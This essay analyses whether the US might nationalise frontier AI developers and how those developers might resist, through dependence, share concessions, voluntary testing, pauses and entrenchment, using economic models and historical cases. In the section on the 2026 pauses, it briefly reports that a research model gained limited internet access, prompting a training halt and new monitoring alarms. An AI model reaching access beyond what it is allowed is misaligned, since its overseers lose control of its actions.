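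Palantir remained a military supplier while the models inside its platform changed. Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military, according to Toh and Mullins. Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and has tools that turn it into recommendations. Toh and Mullins also say Palantir quickly took over Google's part of the original Maven project when Google withdrew in 2018 after employee protests. A developer that wants to be hard to replace might therefore do better by running the system that holds a customer's data than by supplying the best model for it.

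Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, may have had fewer substitutes. In June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using it for offensive cyber operations while the Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a risk. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Within days the government let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The model's usefulness did not prevent the restriction but may have helped shorten it.

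### When dependence invites control

A government that depends on a company also has more reason to control it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists military dependence among the triggers that could bring the United States closer to nationalisation. It argues that once commanders need frontier models for cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer.

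A seizure can also become worthwhile for the government if officials doubt that the company will keep cooperating, as it can when a developer plans to move abroad. In the last row of the table, this happens if officials see more than about an 11% chance that the company will withdraw its services.

A company is therefore best protected if officials know that it could stop cooperating but trust that it will not. Musk's threat to retire Dragon reminded officials that SpaceX could stop cooperating and made them doubt that it would continue. Anthropic never threatened to cut off the military, but Michael argued that it might.

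Officials can reduce their doubts without owning the company, for example by signing a contract that guarantees access to the model or gives them their own copy. According to the Cairo Review, this kind of arrangement is more likely than a direct takeover. AI developers would come to resemble defence contractors, staying private but needing clearances and having to put the government first in a crisis.

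### The argument from staff knowledge

An AI developer may be harder to seize than a rocket company because so much depends on what its researchers know. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years in a technical job at a frontier laboratory, argues that a takeover could destroy what the government wanted. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no fixed recipe for a leading model. Researchers rely on judgement that nobody has fully written down, and each of them knows only part of the work.
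2. The best researchers can easily leave. Many are already rich, other laboratories want them, and California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.
3. The government can replace the managers, but it cannot make researchers stay or do their best.
4. Even a few departures force the remaining teams to reorganise, which delays the next model.
5. The models the government has seized soon fall behind those of competitors.

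The blogger illustrates this with an invented scenario in which the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Some real evidence supports parts of the argument. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the top laboratories by early 2026. About six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA in June (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*), so even an agency with its own experts may need a developer's staff to make full use of a model.

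To see how much the staff matter, suppose that 30 of a developer's value of 100 comes from its current model and computers, and 70 from models it has yet to train. After a seizure the state keeps all of the first part and a share *r* of the second:

*sV* = 30 + 70*r*

With a seizure cost of 10 and cooperation worth 60, seizing the developer is better for the state than cooperating only if *sV* is more than 70. To reach that, the state would need to keep more than 40/70, or about 57%, of the value of future models. If so many researchers left that it kept only 40%, it would gain 48 from seizing the developer, compared with 60 from cooperating.

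### Keeping, replacing or automating the staff

A government that seized an AI developer could try to keep its researchers by paying them to stay and leaving everything else as it was, much as Truman let the steel companies' presidents go on running their mills. Giving 1,000 researchers an extra $5 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, or 1% of the value of a $500 billion company. Money may not persuade people who are already rich, but it would probably keep some of them. Meta's difficulties don't show that this would fail, because Meta had to assemble a new team, while the government would only have to keep an existing one together.

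Forcing researchers to work is harder, and pressure would not make a resentful researcher work well. American courts generally do not order employees to keep working, even under a signed contract, though an employee who breaks one may have to pay damages. Congress could override California's rule letting employees join competitors, and secrecy laws could stop researchers from using classified knowledge elsewhere. The government can pressure foreign researchers more easily, because it can delay their visas or speed them up for companies it favours. SpaceX says in its *S-1/A*, a share-sale filing, that much of the talent it needs is international and that changes in immigration law could limit its hiring.

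Rivals also weaken the argument. If researchers leave a seized company for another American developer, the company suffers, but the government can buy what they produce there. It could also give the seized chips to that developer, which could use them without help from the old staff. The government loses much more if researchers move abroad or give up the work. When OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in 2023, Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees of a seized laboratory could expect similar offers, unless the government took over every leading laboratory at once.

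The most serious threat to the argument is that AI may take over the research. The blogger acknowledges this and contrasts a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated work. Officials can put pressure on a few executives through board seats, regulation or personal liability. In the example above, if automation raised the share of future value that survives a seizure from 40% to 80%, the gain from seizing would rise from 48 to 76, above the 60 that cooperation is worth. A patient government might therefore wait until it no longer needed the researchers. But nobody knows how far automation will go, and the last few dozen people whose judgement a laboratory cannot replace might have more bargaining power than ever.

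### The price of protection

A company that makes itself useful to the government usually comes to depend on the government's money. US agencies provided a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion, or roughly $3.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). SpaceX could lose that annual income in another quarrel with the government.

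Closeness to one government can also put off other customers. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), SpaceX warned investors that seeming too close to the US government and military could reduce its sales to businesses and other countries. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that some foreign governments were already looking for alternatives to its satellites in 2025, though their concern was Musk's unpredictability. An AI developer that sells mainly to businesses around the world could lose more from seeming too close to one government than it earned from defence work.

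Government work may also make a developer worse at what made it indispensable. Classified projects require security clearances, so staff who have them cannot discuss the work with colleagues who don't. Officials can check compliance more easily than they can judge research, which gives a developer that depends on them a reason to concentrate on compliance. If the developer later needs a rescue, the government may ask for board seats in return for loan guarantees, and so gain some of the control the developer had hoped to avoid giving it.

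The government has good reason to become less dependent on AI companies. Toh and Mullins want it to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the data systems. The Pentagon has already added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal for military staff that had offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a company's position weakens once the government can manage without it. Testing several models in advance shortens the time needed to replace a supplier, so losing one disrupts the government less. A supplier that relied on the government for a fifth of its revenue could still lose all of that revenue.

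## Offering the government less than control

A developer that the government could replace may still be able to offer it a pre-emptive concession, which is something a company gives up early so that a harsher measure loses support. The concession could be shares, access for government testers or a slower pace of development. Kennecott made one when it sold Chile 51% of its mine, but Chile later took the rest.

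### Why a voluntary sacrifice can pay

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can forestall regulation by restraining themselves. Their example is pollution, and the key assumption is that political action is costly for the public. People who want a law have to learn about the problem, find allies and pay for lobbying. The events happen in this order:

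1. Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. The public decides whether to pay the cost of organising.
3. If it does, both sides lobby over how much more the companies must cut.

In a simplified version, the public organises only if:

*G* − *g* > *F*

- *G* is what the law would be worth to the public.
- *g* is what the voluntary cut is already worth to it.
- *F* is the cost of organising.

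Suppose the law is worth 100 to the public and organising to get it costs them 30. A voluntary cut worth 70 is just enough to keep them from organising. Suppose also that the law would cost the companies 100 plus 10 for lobbying, while the voluntary cut costs them 50 because they can choose the cheapest measures. The companies save 60 by making the cut. The public ends up with 70 either way, so the companies keep the whole saving.

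Here companies keep the public out of politics by making it better off, so that it has less to gain from political action. Economists more often study how companies keep a rival out of a market by making entry less profitable. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which keeping the public out of politics in this way benefits everyone, once the costs of lobbying are included.

The more easily the government's supporters can organise, the more the companies have to concede. If organising costs more than 100, the companies need not offer anything. If it costs only 5, they have to offer 95. A state-control trigger that is already law makes organising easier, so a developer would get better terms by conceding before Congress passes one.

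The public must also be able to see the concession and trust it to last. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it, but a company can drop a promise once campaigners stop pressing it. If several companies face the same threat, each would prefer that the others make the concession.

### Evidence from toxic emissions

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory by comparing releases of toxic chemicals across US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, because people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. Companies reduced their releases more in states where membership had grown.

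The result fits the theory, but a state with more conservationists may also have stricter inspectors and customers who care more about pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons for voluntary cuts, including avoiding liability or boycotts, attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging stricter standards that would hurt rivals more. The study also measures only whether a threat leads companies to make concessions, not how often the concessions stop a law, which a developer worried about a takeover would need to know.

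### OpenAI's offer of shares

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. AI companies would voluntarily give up shares, and the public would receive the returns, perhaps as a dividend for every household. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

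In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI developers and in other companies that use AI. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to pay for it. OpenAI describes the paper's proposals as early and exploratory.

Trump took up the idea in public on 5 June, a few days after Senator Sanders announced his 50% share levy. He said a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing" and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Supporters in the industry were thinking of stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and wanted other developers to do the same. No other developer had indicated that it would take part,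 according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has supported investment accounts for citizens but denied discussing a government stake in the company.

Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading AI developers. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

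OpenAI says its aim is to share the gains from AI. Steve Bannon called the talks evidence that AI companies fear regulation. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, so the company had a more immediate reason to want the administration's goodwill than avoiding nationalisation.

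The dates also make the Sanders levy an unlikely original motive, since Altman raised the idea more than a year before Sanders proposed the levy. Fear of nationalisation in general is harder to rule out. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had been warning other technology leaders about nationalisation for six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But that dates his warnings back only to about the end of 2025.

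Giving away 5% of the company would be an expensive way to insure against the levy alone. If the levy had a 10% chance of becoming law, the owners' expected loss would be 10% × 50%, or 5% of the company. They would only break even, and only if the deal removed the risk completely. Owners who thought the levy less likely would need another reason to do it, such as public goodwill or quicker decisions on new models.

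### Intel and the difference between shares and control

The model for these proposals is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022 into shares. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though other chip companies' shares had risen too.

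Intel described the government's holding as passive. In the same year, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share", a single share with special powers. It gave the government more say over U.S. Steel than it had over Intel, but no claim on U.S. Steel's profits.

| | Intel | U.S. Steel | Sanders share levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 9.9% | One golden share, with no claim on profits | 50% of each class of shares |
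| Seats on the board | None | One | Several possible |
| Votes | With Intel's board on most matters | A veto over listed decisions, such as moving the headquarters | As a government commission chooses |

Control therefore depends on the rights attached to the shares. OpenAI declined to comment on the 5% report, and it is unclear what votes the shares would carry. Under OpenAI's present structure, the government could not use them to elect a director, because OpenAI's foundation appoints the whole board. A golden share with a veto over new models would give the government far more power, even if it had no market value.

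A passive holding does not limit the government's other powers. Two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned no Intel shares, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job. The deal may have helped him, but Trump had already softened his tone after the two men met.

A government stake in an AI company would also be harder to arrange than the one in Intel. The CHIPS Act had already provided the money for Intel, but Axios reported that a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress.

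### Voluntary testing

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute, now called CAISI, test their major models before and after release. Trump went further in a June 2026 order, asking for a 30-day review of advanced models before release. OpenAI also plans to develop safety standards with other developers "with or without government support".

According to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, Altman urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval before models are released. This is the clearest case of a company offering a milder measure in place of a harsher one, but the harsher measure was not a takeover, and nobody has shown that Altman was trying to avoid one.

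A government may also accept a voluntary agreement because it cannot get anything stronger. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) studies programmes that reward companies with publicity and technical help for meeting environmental goals. It argues that these programmes can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes a pollution tax impossible, whereas earlier research had treated them as a cheap way for companies to pre-empt regulation. In that situation, a company that joins a programme has not prevented a tax, because the tax had no chance of passing.

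Lyon's explanation is plausible for the June order because Trump opposes AI regulation. But a month later the White House was still deciding on OpenAI's release, so the review had begun to work much like an approval process. A concession can grow this way without Congress passing a law.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work twice. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, following a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also introduced monitoring tools that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must stop the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

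OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In its November statement "Managing frontier AI risk", the company said it did this because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier training without live internet access.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay did not follow an incident. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had argued that AI capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also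 moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work would continue. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

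Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates are not directly comparable because they have different endpoints, but a wait that applies to every new model can add up, unlike a single delay.

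None of this establishes that either company was trying to avoid a takeover. A company whose model has reached the internet has good reason to stop and investigate even without political scrutiny. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset from theft. In his November essay, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block risky training. That would be an odd request from a company that only wanted to keep the government out, unless it saw regulation as a way to avoid nationalisation.

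Whatever the motive, the pauses are weak concessions under the pollution model because they may do little to lower the risk and the companies decide when they end. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A pause could still reduce support for a law if six weeks impressed the public and they never heard about the estimate of two to three days.

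### Satisfying the demand for control

Government ownership of shares in an AI company could weaken the case for a takeover because the government would lose money if it damaged the company. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

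The takeover condition suggests that a small stake would not protect a fast-growing company for long. Suppose 60% of a developer's value would survive a seizure, the state already receives 30% through taxes and other benefits, and a seizure would cost $100 billion. A takeover becomes worthwhile for the state once the developer is worth more than $100 billion / (0.6 − 0.3), or about $333 billion. Giving the state a 5% stake would raise its share to 35% and the threshold to $400 billion. A developer that doubled in value every year would grow from $333 billion to $400 billion in about three months.

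The stake might also protect a company by changing how officials regulate it. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government that was both shareholder and regulator might be less willing to enforce safety rules, because enforcement could lower the value of its investment. That reluctance would suit a company that wanted to avoid an emergency order, but it would leave the public less safe.

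### Making control seem normal

A concession can also persuade people that the government is entitled to more. Bannon dismissed small stakes as "tip money" and demanded 50%. After the Intel deal, Trump said he hoped for many more like it, and the administration later acquired stakes in other companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

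To accept 5% of the leading developers, Congress would probably have to create a fund by law, decide who votes its shares and settle how to value them. A takeover would then be easier, because a later Congress that wanted 50% could amend that law instead of writing a new one.

A stake could also lead to control by making a rescue like AIG's more likely. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. If the company ran out of money, a government that already owned shares would have more reason to save it.

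### What would count as evidence

If concessions satisfy people, support for harsher measures should fall after a company makes a concession. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of respondents about a 5% public stake and then asking everyone about nationalisation. Evidence from Congress would be stronger, for example if sponsors of a takeover bill withdrew their support and gave the concession as their reason.

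If concessions normalise government control, later bills are likely to cite the first stake as a precedent or use the same fund, and officials are likely to ask for more from companies that have already given something up than from similar companies that have not. A demand to turn passive shares into voting ones would be especially strong evidence of normalisation.

The evidence so far is thin. Sanders met Altman in early June and still introduced a bill for 50% later that month, but he was never likely to settle for 5%. The reactions of undecided legislators matter most. Trump ruled out nationalisation before any AI developer had handed over shares, so a transfer cannot explain his decision, although the offer might have influenced it.

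## Racing to become entrenched before a trigger takes effect

Instead of offering a concession, a developer could try to grow so fast that a takeover looks too costly by the time the law allows one. This is entrenchment, which means reaching a position, before a rule takes effect, that makes applying the rule costly for the government or the public. It can take three forms:

- **Exempt status:** the company starts or finishes an activity early enough that the new rule does not cover it.
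- **Dependent customers:** so many people rely on the company that officials fear their reaction.
- **Spread ownership:** so many voters own shares that a takeover would cost a large part of the electorate money.

### Acting before the rule applies

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of an endangered species living on their land. If the species has not arrived yet, the owner can legally cut down the trees that would attract it. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners in North Carolina did this to keep the red-cockaded woodpecker away. The bird nests in old pines and can travel up to 15 miles to find new habitat. One colony could stop an owner from selling timber worth $30,000 to $200,000.

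Lueck and Michael studied 1,199 forest plots, 385 of which owners harvested between 1984 and 1990. They compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few, allowing for the age and value of the trees. They estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being harvested with no colonies within 15 miles and a 50.9% chance with 171, the average where the birds were most common. They also estimated that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres to avoid the law, enough to support 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

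All the owners were subject to the same law but had different chances of attracting a woodpecker, which makes this better evidence than a rise in logging after the law passed. However, colonies within five miles, which should have worried owners most, had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that the law may already have stopped some of these owners from cutting. They could not tell whether the law did more harm than good, because it also protected trees where woodpeckers already lived.

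Companies may respond more readily than individuals. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) found that industrial landowners cut timber early and other private owners did not. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimated that the prospect of habitat protection brought land development forward by about a year.

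Economists have looked for the same behaviour among fuel producers. Owners of coal or oil who expect a climate policy to reduce their future sales may sell more now, an effect Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox. In 2014, Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested the idea on a US acid rain law that was passed in 1990 and took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell between those years, as the theory predicts, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal. But they did not burn more of the high-sulphur coal that the law would penalise most.

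Producers seem to speed up before an expected rule, but sometimes only slightly. Derek Lemoine studied a US Senate climate bill that collapsed in April 2010. Coal futures rose when it failed, and in 2017 he estimated that the prospect of the bill had added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions, about 0.2% of what the US emits in a year.

An AI developer could try to finish training a model before a law took effect. The EU's AI Act gives developers a small incentive to do this, because general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, so either the extra time was not worth hurrying for or the model was not ready. An exemption for one model is worth less than an exemption for a building or a felled forest, since a model can become outdated within a year. A developer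 would gain much more from an exemption that covered the whole company and its future models.

### Growing too big to ban

Some companies have grown first and changed the law afterwards. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes businesses whose plans depend on changing the law. Its main example is Uber, which launched in many cities where its legality was doubtful and sometimes priced rides at a loss. The low prices attracted users whom Uber could then ask to contact officials.

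When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. In 2015, New York mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a rule that Uber opposed. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed passengers a 25-minute wait. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

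Uber's victory in New York lasted three years. In August 2018 it lost a vote, and the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Cars that already had licences could keep working, and Uber had a large fleet on the road by then, so its early growth partly exempted it from the limit.

Uber is also famous because it succeeded. Barry and Pollman mention Napster and Aereo, two media start-ups that went bankrupt after legal defeats. A fair test of this strategy would follow every company that tried it, including those that closed before becoming well known. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, also examine contests over Uber in cities, state legislatures and courts. A company that wins in one of these can still lose in another.

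### Paying to become too big to fail

Banks can become entrenched by growing so large that the government would rescue them to protect the economy. If bankers value this protection, they should pay more for a merger that takes their bank past the size at which they expect a rescue. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) studied 406 American bank mergers announced from 1991 to 2004. No official list of banks the government would rescue existed in the 1990s, so the paper used $100 billion of assets as one likely threshold.

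In eight mergers that took the combined bank past $100 billion in assets, the buyers paid at least $15.3 billion more in total than Brewer and Jagtiani would have expected from the deals' other features. Banks that crossed the threshold could also borrow more cheaply afterwards. The evidence on price is weaker than the $15.3 billion suggests, because large deals tend to have large premiums in dollars. When Brewer and Jagtiani measured the premium as a percentage of the target's market price, the result was significant only at the 10% level. Eight mergers are also too few to rule out that buyers were paying for other benefits of size, such as market power.

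A rescue protects a company's lenders and customers, but not necessarily its owners, as AIG's shareholders found in 2008. Being too important to fail could therefore give the government a reason to take over an AI developer that wants to stay private.

### Turning voters into shareholders

Biais and Perotti (2002), in *Machiavellian Privatization*, model how a government can use share sales to win elections and protect privatised companies from its successor:

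1. A market-oriented government sells a state company. Middle-income voters would normally favour the opposition, which promises more redistribution.
2. The government sets a low price and rations the shares, so that these voters buy enough of them.
3. The opposition's policies would now reduce the value of the shares, so the new shareholders vote for the government.

Everyone's expectations matter in this model. Biais and Perotti explain in a longer summary of the 1998 version, *Machiavellian Underpricing*, that if people expect the opposition to win, they may not buy shares, and the opposition then wins because so few voters own any. Giving shares away solves this problem. The plan can still fail if inequality is extreme, or if the government has to give insiders so much of the company that too little is left for voters.

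They cite evidence that governments sell shares more cheaply in more unequal countries, as the model predicts. But this evidence concerns how governments design the sales, and does not show that buyers changed their votes.

Britain's privatisations of the 1980s show that this protection can be incomplete. The Conservative government sold shares in British Telecom to about two million people in 1984, and sold other utilities later. Labour eventually gave up its promises to renationalise most of them. In 1997, however, a Labour government imposed a one-off tax of about £5.2 billion on privatised utilities. It based the tax on the low sale prices that had attracted voters, charging each company according to the gap between its sale price and a higher value calculated from its later profits.

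### How many shares would protect an AI developer?

Anthropic raised $81.34 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock-market listing in history. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. The Sanders share levy, which would give the government half of each large AI company, could be used to estimate whether that allocation is enough to change votes.

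Suppose a company is worth *V*, there are *N* households, and one of them owns shares worth *h*. The levy costs that household *h*/2. If the government shares out the benefits of its half equally, each household gains *V*/2*N*. A household therefore loses overall only if:

*h* > *V*/*N*

In other words, the household must own more than an equal share of the company. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Divided among roughly 135 million American households, that puts the break-even holding at about $11,000. If individual investors bought the full 20% of the offering, and all of them were American, their purchases averaged about $120 per American household. Even if American households had bought every share in the offering, the average would have been about $600.

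Voters may doubt that the government would pass on its gains. If they expected only a tenth of the promised benefit, the break-even holding would fall to $1,100, still well above the average. Adding shares in other AI companies does not change the rule, because the richest tenth of households own most American shares and the typical household owns less than an equal part. Voters might still oppose the levy if they feared it would pull down the whole stock market, including companies it did not cover.

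Anthropic's shares rose 17.1% on their first day. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, estimates that the company gave up roughly $20 billion by selling too cheaply. Biais and Perotti's model predicts low prices, but SpaceX's shares also jumped 19.2% in June, and companies often underprice a listing to make sure it sells. Much of the gain went to large institutions, which do not vote in elections. There is no sign that Anthropic chose the price to protect itself from the government.

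### Does racing make sense for AI developers?

The case for racing has three premises:

1. Developers can foresee the trigger.
2. Growing faster before it takes effect gives them protection.
3. The protection lasts after the trigger takes effect.

By the time Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, members of Congress had introduced or announced the share levy, both emergency-order bills and the superintelligence ban. Developers therefore had plenty of warning, but they may not have expected the bills to pass. SpaceX began trading on 12 June, six days before Senator Sanders introduced the levy, and companies prepare such listings for months. *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO* (Rogers, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved its listing from 2026 to 2027, whereas a developer racing to gain shareholders before a takeover law would have had reason to list sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused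 or delayed some training during the year. Rapid growth is weak evidence of such a race, since developers want more customers and computing power whether or not Congress is considering a takeover.

The second premise is weak when applied to exempt status. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has already trained a model above its compute threshold, and the Sanders levy depends on yearly receipts, so starting early would not exempt a company from either.

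Customers could offer more protection, especially as businesses build AI into their own software. Reuters reported in November that businesses now account for most of OpenAI's sales. But Uber's users fought rules that would have made rides harder to get, while a government that takes over an AI developer can keep the service running, and customers may not care who owns it. They would therefore do more to protect the company from an emergency order that switches off a model than from a change of ownership. Even if a model were switched off, many could move to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude in about seven months.

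Spreading ownership creates more opposition to a levy than to a short suspension, because shareholders have more to lose from one. But shareholdings are still far too small to turn most voters against a levy.

Public shareholding may protect a company for longer through index funds, which keep their shares, than through individual buyers, who can sell before the next election. According to Rogers, Anthropic will enter the Russell and Nasdaq indexes on 11 and 21 December. Revell (2026) writes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that this could give many Americans a stake through their retirement accounts. But savers who do not know they own part of a company are unlikely to vote to protect it.

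The banks' experience is discouraging, because they had paid billions to reach a size that later brought them extra rules and a new way for the government to take control. The Dodd-Frank Act originally set the threshold for stricter supervision at $50 billion, half the size that Brewer and Jagtiani had treated as too big to fail. The act also created a procedure for putting large failing financial firms into receivership. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2014) adds that the powers used in the 2008 rescues had since expired or become narrower.

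### When speed makes a takeover more likely

A developer that speeds up may reach a capability threshold sooner or cause an accident that persuades Congress to act. The AI Kill Switch Act followed an incident at OpenAI. In a hypothetical case, a $500 billion developer would lose half its value in a takeover, while speeding up would cost it $5 billion in waste and mistakes.

| Situation | Chance of takeover law | Chance that entrenchment works | Expected loss, including the $5 billion |
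|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does not race | 10% | 0% | $25 billion |
| It races | 10% | 50% | $17.5 billion |
| It races, which makes the law more likely | 20% | 50% | $30 billion |
| It races, but the law is back-dated | 10% | 10% | $27.5 billion |

Racing benefits the developer in the second row, where it leaves the chance of a law unchanged, but not once it raises that chance above 16%. A developer cannot know these probabilities, and managers who are confident in their safety work may underestimate how much they add to the risk.

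Competition makes restraint harder for AI developers, because one that slows down can lose customers to rivals that do not. By contrast, a landowner who cuts down pines does not force a neighbour to do the same. If all the developers speed up, each takes on the burden of moving faster and none becomes harder to replace. The industry might gain some protection, because the government would find it difficult to take over several huge companies at once. But speeding up could also increase the danger that leads to a law, and each developer bears only part of the resulting risk.

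Size also attracts attention. In October, as Anthropic prepared to list, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed the company about AI risk, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). She might have done so without the listing, but a public company must publish its revenue and ownership, which makes it easier for legislators to write a threshold that covers it.

### Choosing the date

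Legislators can weaken the incentive to race by choosing which activity a rule covers. A law that exempts everything in place on some future date gives companies a reason to act before that date. Lueck and Michael report that in early 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months.

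One remedy is to apply the rule from the day it is announced. The law against corporate inversions that Congress passed in October 2004 covered American companies that had moved their legal seat abroad after 4 March 2003. Companies that rushed to move in the 19 months before it passed gained nothing by doing so, while those that had moved earlier kept their advantage. The sponsors of an AI bill could similarly make its date of introduction the cut-off. Developers would then have less to gain from racing while Congress debated, provided they believed the final law would keep that date.

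Companies may start racing before a trigger is even proposed. In Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, landowners began clearing pines when they learned that federal mapmakers were looking for woodpecker habitat, before the government had designated any, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). AI developers with good lobbyists could likewise hear about a bill months before its introduction. A cut-off based on a company's size at an earlier date would not help if the company had already grown by that date.

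Back-dating has legal limits too. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for conduct that was lawful at the time, so the prison terms in the proposed superintelligence ban could not apply to training that a developer finished before Congress passed it. Congress could still forbid the company to keep using the model. Back-dating can also cancel an exemption, but customers would still depend on the company and retirement accounts would still hold its shares.

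Another option is to make the rule less severe. In 1992 the US Fish and Wildlife Service roughly halved the area of old pine that owners had to protect for each woodpecker colony. From 1995, owners who agreed to protect an existing population could get a promise of no further restrictions. A later analysis by Lueck found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. This is consistent with owners having less to lose if a woodpecker arrived, though other changes may have contributed. A takeover law that paid owners the full value of their company would similarly give developers less reason to race, but it would cost the government much more.
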